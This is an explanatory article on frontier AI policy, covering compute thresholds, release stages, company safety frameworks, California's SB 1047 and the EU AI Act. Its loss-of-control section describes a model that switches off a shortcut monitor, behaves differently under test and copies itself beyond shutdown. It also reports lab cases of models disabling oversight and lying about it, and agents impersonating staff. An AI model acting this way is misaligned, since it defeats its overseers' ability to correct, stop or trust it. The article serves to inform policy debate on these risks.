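# Catastrophic risk and rapid deployment in policy for frontier AI developers

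## Catastrophic risk, frontier developers and the decision to release

Policy for frontier AI developers covers the company rules, laws and government practices that shape how developers build, test and release the most capable AI models. Much of it deals with catastrophic risk, the chance that a model causes mass casualties or very large damage. The companies and many of the governments that oversee them also want new models released soon, because they expect revenue, scientific progress and strategic advantage. Testing a model for dangers and building protections against any that are found both take time.

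A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, treats five as the largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. High costs keep the group small. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

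### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Legislators have mostly used training compute to define which models a statute covers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model, not the number performed per second. A statute that instead applied to "the most capable models" would leave a company unsure, before it started a project, whether the statute covered it. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100 chip running at full capacity for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, which would take ten thousand of those chips a little over five weeks.

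The case for using training compute as a measure of risk is that more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error (a pattern described by scaling laws), and lower error tends to come with greater capability. More capable models have more capabilities that can be misused and do more damage when they fail. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is only a crude proxy for risk, but they favor it because it is practical. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins, and cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. Because using more compute costs more, small firms stay out of scope. Heim and Koessler want compute used as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do or help with something catastrophic, should then determine what protections it needs.

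Some of that argument is now out of date. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Developers have since shifted effort into reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards good outputs, and into letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the original training run as an example of a proxy that went wrong for this reason. The thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) all count training compute, and none attaches a duty to compute used when the model is answering, so a developer can make a model more capable by increasing that compute without bringing it closer to a legal threshold. Increasing a model's size also improves it less than it used to. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*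 reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the compute figure. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For OpenAI's o1 and o3, it gave no number. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Compute is still a decent way to identify the companies that matter, but a poor way to rank the dangers of their models.

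### Misuse and loss of control

Most harm from AI is far from catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large American developers, reserves its strictest procedures for risks where a model adds something that existing tools don't, the damage could be very large, there is a plausible way for it to happen, and events could move too fast to stop or reverse. For scale, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Two quite different kinds of event could cause harm on that scale.

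In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. For example, someone with a little laboratory training might want to release a dangerous pathogen. Published papers describe much of the science, but most such people fail at the practical work because they have no experienced colleague to help them diagnose a failed experiment. A model that can do this removes one obstacle. The harm can be large because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker releases it.

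The fullest survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, using material published before December 2025. They cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Making a weapon takes more than answering questions, though, and equipment and regulated materials remain hard to get. Early experiments comparing people with and without a model's help found little or no effect, but a later one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. Several developers had not established that their 2025 models could help someone make a weapon, but added protections because they could not rule it out.

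Computer attacks are the other main form of misuse, and the evidence for them comes from real operations. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Polls in June and September 2026 by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had suffered a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. That is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but it is very little evidence about the risk of a single catastrophic attack, such as one on a power grid, which a household survey would not detect in advance.

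Developers could lose control of a model without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company sets a new model to work on the company's research code, with permission to edit files and start training runs. Training has rewarded the model for high scores, and it has learned to get them by any method that works, including switching off a monitor that flags its shortcuts. It behaves well in tests because it can distinguish them from ordinary work. It then copies itself to rented servers, where the copies keep running beyond the reach of an engineer's shutdown command. The harm could be large because the model can copy itself, act quickly and use whatever the copies can access, such as cloud platforms, financial systems or the training of the next model. Some experts think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, while others think the whole scenario is implausible.

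Parts of that scenario have occurred in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about having done so. They also describe a model that copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. For the full scenario to happen in the real world, a model would need sufficient capability, a tendency to use it that way, and a setting that gives it the necessary access, all at the same time. Bengio and colleagues judged at the end of 2025 that systems lacked the capability, mainly because they failed to stay on track during long tasks.

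A judgment of that kind can go out of date within a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has two entries from November 2026 that support different conclusions. Epoch gave six models, including the two that top its capability index, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. It also reported that in October AI agents had probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during an outside group's alignment evaluation, without reaching private data. Poor performance at office work offers little assurance of safety, because even an unreliable model needs to succeed only once at an escape or a break-in.

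The distinction matters for policy because the remedies differ. Against misuse a developer can put barriers between the user and the model: refusals, monitoring, closed accounts. Those barriers matter more as more people get access. None of them helps much when the model itself is the problem, and that danger can begin before any customer has seen the product. (The categories do overlap. A person could instruct a model to slip its controls, or steal one and remove its safeguards.)

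### From training to downloadable weights

Release is a series of steps, and a developer can stop at any of them. During training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, the model exists only in the developer's data centres. Almost everything is still reversible at this stage, since the developer can remove dangerous material from the data, halt the run or delete the model. The main risk is theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run and alter it.

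The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model. This stage may be less cautious than it sounds. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also give these versions permissions that no customer would get, such as writing to experimental code or launching training runs. Outsiders see none of this, because no customers or independent researchers are using the model. The company can switch the model off quickly, but undoing its work is harder when the company relies on AI to write code and develop new models. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code and that Claude helps to design its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research group Apollo Research, found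 that governance of internal deployment was apparently absent.

In a limited release, the developer gives chosen outsiders access to the model, perhaps vetted security firms or a few hundred testers. They use it through the developer's own interface, an arrangement the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises, this lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. The developer learns about faults while few people can exploit them, but it cannot take back anything a tester has already learned or copied.

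General release through a service keeps those controls but gives everyone access to the model. People who want harmful answers will try rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and some will succeed. The developer can then fix the fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. But competitors can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation, and withdrawing the original does not affect those models.

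The last step, publishing the weights for anyone to download, cannot be reversed, because copies will survive on private machines even if the hosting site deletes its own. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that the developer can then no longer see how people use the model, trace abuse to a source or make anyone install a fix, and that users can train the safeguards away. Tse and colleagues add that running and modifying the very largest models takes serious computing power and expertise, so at the frontier this danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. They leave loss of control out of their list of added risks because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse.

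Open weights have advantages too. Researchers can inspect the model directly, hospitals can run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and people in poorer countries can adapt a system they could not afford to train. A developer may also argue that its model adds little danger when similar ones are already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can be true of each release while the small increases in danger add up to a large one.

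Open-weight releases limit how long other developers' caution can protect people. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. If that gap holds, a company that keeps a dangerous hacking ability behind a monitored service gives the world roughly half a year to prepare before something comparable can be downloaded. That delay is useful, particularly if defenders use it to patch their systems.

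### What speed buys

Releasing a model earns a developer money for its next one and helps it win users before a rival does. By the end of 2025, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Scientists are among the most eager users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using language models. These acknowledgments show use, not benefit, and nobody has good figures for how much sooner a treatment arrives when a model is released two months earlier. But if models do speed up drug discovery or diagnosis, delaying a release also harms people, and they are harder to identify than the victims of an attack.

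Defence is another reason to release a model quickly. A model that can help attackers find flaws in software can also help the software's owners find and fix them first, but only if the owners have access to it. This argument is strongest when attackers already have a comparable model. When they don't, it favours a limited release to defenders more than a general one. Governments similarly argue that if a rival country will deploy the capability anyway, a country that holds back may lose economic and military advantage without making anyone safer.

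However, this care takes time. To measure whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, a developer must recruit novices and wait while they do it. It must also build safeguards, have people attack them, fix the weaknesses, and test them again. A developer a few weeks ahead of its nearest competitor can lose its whole lead this way. Bengio and colleagues write that companies may skimp on precautions because they could lose market share to less cautious firms.

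Safety and speed conflict only in part, because much safety work doesn't delay a release. Developers already alternate between training and testing, so some checks can finish before training does. They can often fix faults in a hosted service after launch, and some faults only appear in ordinary use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different levels of risk may warrant different release strategies, which lets a company take one step quickly while it holds back the next. Waiting is worthwhile when it would reveal something the developer doesn't know, and when the harm would occur before anyone could correct it. Publishing weights meets the second condition almost by definition. Giving an untested model wide permissions inside the company may meet it too, even though that step doesn't involve a release.

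The developer has most of the information needed to judge whether those conditions hold. Any delay also hurts the developer, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Governments can represent those people, but they know less about the model, and many also want it released quickly. Policy therefore has to settle when catching a danger requires delay and who decides.

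## Company safety frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Developers gave the first detailed answers. In July 2023 the leading American developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and to protect model weights from theft. They did not specify a test result that would stop a release. In September 2023 ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, proposed that developers specify such results.

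METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a document in which a developer states what level of capability its current protections can handle. The developer also commits in advance to stop deploying models, or stop making them more capable, under specified conditions until the protections improve. Companies have given these documents various names, but "safety framework" fits all of them.

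Anthropic, which had worked on the idea with METR, published the first company safety framework on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own description of the idea. The British government was then preparing a summit at Bletchley Park, and its Technology Secretary asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's guidance for the companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices. The summit, on 1 and 2 November, produced a declaration about the risks of frontier AI but no rules for companies. OpenAI published its framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024.

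Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government, which secured the pledges together with South Korea, stressed that the signatories included companies from China and the Middle East as well as the United States. Each company promised to publish its own framework. The text, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), commits signatories to assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would be "deemed intolerable", and explain how they will keep risks below them. A company that can't do so commits, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model. The companies chose their own thresholds, and no government gained power to enforce them.

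### The threshold-and-safeguard mechanism

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks by then, and METR found that all three had the same basic design. Each company promises to take certain precautions before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability.

A framework begins with a threat, a specific way a model could lead to catastrophe. Most of the early work concerned models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, copy themselves onto rented servers and earn the money to pay for them, or automate AI research. OpenAI added persuasion. The frameworks covered misuse more fully than loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treated even autonomy as a misuse risk and left the risk of a model acting against humans for a later version. Anthropic (2023) did list models that behave contrary to their designers'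 intentions as a source of catastrophe.

Next, the developer sets a capability threshold, the minimum a model must be able to do for the threat to become real. Anthropic organized its thresholds into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. It also defined level 3 and promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model. Anthropic admitted that this approach involved some "building the airplane while flying it".

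Anthropic set its threshold by a model's underlying abilities, regardless of any refusals it had learned, because a model that refuses questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them. Anthropic thought that someone could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost. Its testers therefore had to work with versions that didn't refuse, and use the best methods they knew to bring out what the model could do.

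The tests also have to be frequent enough to give warning before a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic promised a round of tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that accounts for better training methods as well as more chips. If a new technique achieves the same capability with half the operations, a training run that uses it counts as twice as much effective compute. Anthropic also aimed for its tests to give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

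Suppose the danger begins at some level *T*. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches *T*/6 and finds nothing. The next round comes after a fourfold increase, at about two thirds of *T*, which is still early enough to give warning. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, with a buffer of the same size, so in the same worst case its next test would come right at *T*. Both calculations depend on a guess about where *T* lies. Both companies also added a round of tests for every three months of work on a finished model, since fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and better tools can make a model more dangerous without a new training run.

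If a test gives a warning, the developer must add security against theft of the model weights and safeguards against misuse by people with ordinary access to the model. For level 3 models, Anthropic promised security that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at significant expense. It would not deploy such a model until world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it, which it expected to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic. It would also run automated detection of misuse and keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but had not yet decided which levels each capability would require.

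The promise to halt made these documents more than a list of good practices. If a test gave a warning and the security for the next level wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too sensitive, it would write a better one, revise the policy and continue. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its chief executive and head of security would meet to consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. For the most extreme cases, such as a model that could cause human extinction, METR went further and suggested that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely.

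The original versions differed a good deal in what would trigger a halt and who would decide.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels; only 1 to 3 defined | Low, Medium, High and Critical in each of four risk categories | Seven "Critical Capability Levels" in four domains |
| Test interval | Every 4× effective compute and every 3 months | Every 2× effective compute, and as needed | Aim of every 6× effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
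| What stops release | Experts can still extract seriously dangerous help | Risk is still High or Critical after safeguards | Deployment safeguards are not ready |
| What stops further training | Weight security for the next level is not ready | Risk is still Critical after safeguards | Weight security is not ready, unless "additional protocols" keep the model below the threshold |
| Who is responsible | A Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy; the board approves changes to it | Chief executive or a delegate decides; the board can overrule | Names nobody |

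### A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) spells out the chain of decisions most fully. For a model in training that is getting good at biology, the threshold for High risk is "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a biological threat. Its example of basic training is an introductory undergraduate course. A model that only helps existing experts make a known weapon counts as Medium, and one that would enable anybody at all counts as Critical.

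OpenAI's Preparedness team first tests the model without safeguards, including a version fine-tuned for the misuse being tested, to see the worst an attacker could get from it. In OpenAI's published sample test, undergraduates with some biology coursework write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent. Some have only a search engine, and others also have the model. The team compares the two groups' work for accuracy, completeness and innovation, then runs the same comparison with biologists who hold doctorates. If neither the undergraduates nor the biologists do any better with the model, the risk is Low.

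OpenAI didn't say how much better the students would have to do with the model for the risk to count as High. Its sample scorecard, labelled purely illustrative, has "X%" where the results would go. The team therefore has to judge whether the improvement is large enough. It makes the case for a High rating in its monthly report, or asks for a faster review if the matter is urgent.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company. The group weighs the evidence, and its chair sends the case and proposed next steps to OpenAI's leadership and copies the board of directors. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The advisory group has no veto, and the leadership may decide without it.

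Once the leadership accepts the High rating, OpenAI must have security tight enough to prevent theft of the model, and it may not deploy the model until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium. It might train the model to refuse, remove dangerous material from the training data, or give access only to trusted customers. The team then repeats its tests on the protected version, again trying to find the worst case. If the students no longer get the kind of help that defines High, the leadership can approve the release. In a similar scenario about persuasion, an outside audit also confirms the result before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

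If safeguards could not bring a model's rating below High, OpenAI would not release it but could continue training it. It would have to stop development only if safeguards could not bring the rating below Critical. OpenAI also defined deployment as release for "external impact", so its staff could still use a High model. METR had recommended in its biological weapons example that a developer unable to prevent misuse should have to withhold the model even internally. Anthropic applied its level 3 deployment safeguards to internal use, and would have paused training at a comparable capability level if security for the weights was not ready. A model that enabled a student to write a competent weapons protocol might therefore have led Anthropic to pause training but OpenAI only to delay release.

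### Why both sides could accept it

METR wrote its proposal for both people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups disagreed about when dangerous capabilities would appear, if ever, but they could still agree on what a company should do if they did. Someone who expected these capabilities to be decades away would see little downside in promising to act when they appeared, while someone who expected them within two years would see that promise as a commitment to stop.

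Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Hubinger complained that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy position, whereas good RSPs were a concrete proposal and "basically necessary as a first step". Under these policies, scaling would go ahead only if the evaluations allowed it.

The design suited developers because, at first, they had to give up very little. Anthropic told customers that the policy did not alter current uses of Claude. When it announced its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks covered as "beyond the reach of present-day models" and gave itself until early 2025 to implement it fully. Developers had to work on tests and security, but they had no product to hold back. They could also still sell a model that crossed a threshold if they had the protections ready. METR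 emphasized this for biology, where it expected dangerous abilities to arrive together with ones that were very useful for medical research.

Another argument for these frameworks was that companies could try things out faster than a legislature could, which mattered because nobody knew in 2023 which tests to run or how much security was enough. METR hoped that governments would later draw on this experience, and on the people who had it, to write better rules. The companies would also learn which protections to work on first, since a missing one could delay their next model.

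This conditional design depends on reliable tests. METR conceded that it might not be possible to build tests that reliably catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms. A missed warning would let a dangerous model through, while repeated false alarms would cause the delay that the design was supposed to avoid. The design also postpones any halt until a company has already paid for a powerful model and wants to sell it, so carrying out a halt would be much harder than agreeing to one was in 2023, when no model was near a threshold.

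### Objections at the time

Many critics found the thresholds vague. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document as better than expected, but said that several parts needed more detail and that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. Mowshowitz also thought some thresholds were too high. OpenAI's Critical level for autonomy, for instance, describes a model that can already survive and copy itself in the outside world, or steal its own weights. A company that notices only at that point may be too late to halt anything.

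The companies largely accepted the criticism that their thresholds were vague. OpenAI called its levels speculative and its document a beta version, and Anthropic said that experts still disagreed about which threats were realistic. That is a fair reply for biology, where measuring the danger takes experiments with people, but a threshold could be more exact when the ability was easier to test. For autonomy, Anthropic published five sample tasks, such as building a simple worm that spreads across undefended machines on a test network. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, each with a budget of roughly $1,000, and it would reach the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic expected to change the tasks, but an outsider could at least have told whether a model had passed them. The company later gave its biological threshold a more definite baseline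 too, comparing what a would-be attacker could do with the model to what the same person could do with online resources from 2023.

A second objection was that each company wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results itself, and could revise its framework if it disliked what the results implied. OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of the group meant to advise it. In response, Anthropic promised to publish test results where possible and to give its board a quarterly report noting any failures. OpenAI promised independent audits, but the company would decide how often they took place. Google DeepMind said only that it would explore how to involve independent third parties. A board can restrain executives, but it is also responsible for the company's commercial success, so none of these measures was a close substitute for an outside inspector.

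According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's new AI Safety Institute the access they had promised. Less than six months had passed since the Bletchley summit, and some of the delay may have been practical. Still, it was an early example of developers not yet keeping a safety pledge, and the government had no means of enforcing it.

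A company that broke its framework risked embarrassment, and perhaps the loss of some staff, but no fine. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023, after readers objected, it edited its proposal to make clear that it did not regard these policies as a substitute for regulation. It defended them on the grounds that companies could adopt them quickly and regulators could build on them. This seems right, but it means that the value of the frameworks depends heavily on whether laws followed.

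The hardest objection was that if careful companies halted development, less careful rivals might take the lead. METR suggested an escape clause in response. A developer that thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, might in some cases continue. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic adopted a much narrower version, under which it might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

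An escape clause makes a promise easier to sign, but weakens it when keeping it would hurt the company most. METR's demand for public candour would have helped somewhat, because few companies would want to announce that their own product was a catastrophic risk. But a company could also give way to its rivals without invoking any clause, by changing the baseline against which it measures its model's risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes two baselines. A developer can measure risk against a fixed point in the past, which may put it at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Or it can count only the risk its model adds to what already exists, which lets risk build up gradually, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep". In 2023 Anthropic ruled out the second method for rival language models, so it could not use a competitor's dangerous model to excuse one of its own.

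The Seoul commitments were an attempt to get every developer to make the same promise, so that none would risk falling behind competitors by keeping it. They spread the practice. By December 2025 twenty companies had signed and twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which checked each document for the main parts of the mechanism. All twelve included safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only seven said they intended to bring out a model's full capabilities during tests, without which a threshold may never trigger. These counts cover what the companies wrote, not what they did. The parts most likely to delay a product were most often missing. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to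 businesses, set no capability thresholds and gave no conditions for halting deployment or development.

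## California's vetoed bill and the EU AI Act

In 2024 two legislatures tried to turn promises like these into law. California state senator Scott Wiener wrote Senate Bill 1047, which he called a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The European Union had adopted its AI Act that June, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce the rules for frontier developers until August 2026.

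### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have had the same duties for the resulting model. No model had yet passed 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would have first applied to the next generation of models.

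Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The frameworks of 2023 were often too vague for this. The company also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and show the state's Attorney General the full version on request.

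The bill required the developer to test, before using or releasing the finished model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". One kind was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally except to train it, test it or comply with the law. The limit on internal use would have closed the gap that OpenAI's first framework left.

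Under the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", a developer would have had to be able to stop training and shut down every copy of the model under its control. The requirement did not cover copies on other people's machines, so a company that published its weights would not have had to disable them remotely. Open-weight developers would still have found the protocol hard to write, because it had to assess what people could do with a model after modifying it, including by removing its safeguards, and published weights make such changes easy.

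From 2026 each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Companies that rent out computing power would also have had duties when a customer bought enough to train a covered model. They would have had to establish who the customer was, how they were paying and whether they meant to train such a model, and be able to cut the customer off. The smallest cluster in scope had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, at which it would have taken about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

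Only the Attorney General could sue under these provisions. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. The bill required reasonable care, so a harmful outcome alone would not have made a developer liable. Courts could consider, among other things, whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models. This factor would have favored a developer that matched its peers, even if their protocols were weak.

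### The case for and against the bill

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Wiener told TechCrunch that society tends to wait for a technology to do harm and then wring its hands, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. Waiting is especially bad when the harm could be catastrophic.

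Opponents expected the bill to drive innovation away. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, agreed that work on AI safety was critical but said this bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. Legal uncertainty was a better objection than the cost of paperwork and auditors, which can't have been the main problem for a company spending $100 million on one training run. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own thresholds, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide afterwards whether a risk had been "unreasonable", at a time when even the developers' own thresholds were vague. A cautious company might have delayed a harmless model because it couldn't prove the model was harmless.

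In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and rejected the view that the state had no role. But he objected to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

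These objections conflict, since one implies that the bill is too narrow and the other that it is too strict. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes a post in which Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill for not going far enough, among other criticisms. The objection about settings seems weak for catastrophic misuse. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, and the danger comes from what the model can do, whatever it is normally used for.

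### Small models that a size test would miss

Newsom's point about smaller models soon had a test case. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model with a purported cost of only $6 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the full cost of the computing that led to R1 was much higher. Even so, R1 fell well outside SB 1047's definition.

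The bill would have partly addressed this by having a state agency update the compute threshold every year from 2027, so that it tracked models posing a significant risk. But the $100 million minimum could rise only with inflation, so a $6 million model would have stayed exempt however low the agency set the compute threshold. One way around this appears in Michigan's later bill, H.B. 4668, which covers a model that cost as little as $5 million in compute if its developer has spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year.

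Newsom was right that the bill would have missed some models, but dangerous abilities may usually appear first in models from the largest developers. R1 showed that a cheap model could perform well, but not that it could cause a catastrophe. Mythos, the model that alarmed governments in April 2026, came from Anthropic, one of the largest developers, and could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. Open-weight models also still trail the best closed models in cyber capability. If this order usually holds, a size test would cover the first models with a dangerous ability but miss the cheaper ones that acquire it later. That gap is a good reason to add a way to cover small models, but not to leave large ones unregulated. A small model built specifically for biology may be an exception, because general capability matters less there.

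### The EU's thresholds and the Code of Practice

The EU Act has a way of reaching small models. It presumes that any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also designate a model below that line. As of May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10²⁶ operations in Epoch AI's data and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU threshold therefore takes in roughly eighteen models, where SB 1047 would have covered at most three. (Both counts are probably too low, because developers often don't publish their compute.)

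Designation depends on someone noticing the small model in time. The Act gives part of that job to a Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, members started work in June 2026 and can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk.

Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²³ operations must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. For models with systemic risk, the Act also requires developers to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act gives few details about these four duties because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 how best to carry them out. Legislators left the details to a Code of Practice, which experts drafted with the companies and others and finished in 2025. Signing the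 code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the four duties and show the AI Office how they do so.

A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is building one of these models. If it has signed the Code, it also writes a safety framework, identifies the ways the model could do serious harm, and defines tiers of risk, stating which level it considers acceptable. It tests the model against those tiers, adds safeguards and protects the weights. After release, it keeps reviewing the framework and reports serious incidents, with shorter deadlines for graver ones. The list of risks covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as the American bills do, and also large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

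CSIS cites Oxford researchers who compared the Code with companies' published frameworks and found a great deal of alignment. The Code added fairly little work for a developer that already followed its own framework, but a regulator could now ask whether the company had done what it said.

The most disputed part of the Code was its requirement for an independent evaluation. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act, which lets a developer do its own testing. Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text lets a developer skip the outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find adequate experts.

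The exception for similar models saves time when a new version differs little from the last. But it depends heavily on how "similar" is interpreted, because a modest update can bring a new ability, and the developer is the one arguing that it hasn't. The exception for a shortage of experts would matter less if there were more qualified evaluators. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that evaluators need.

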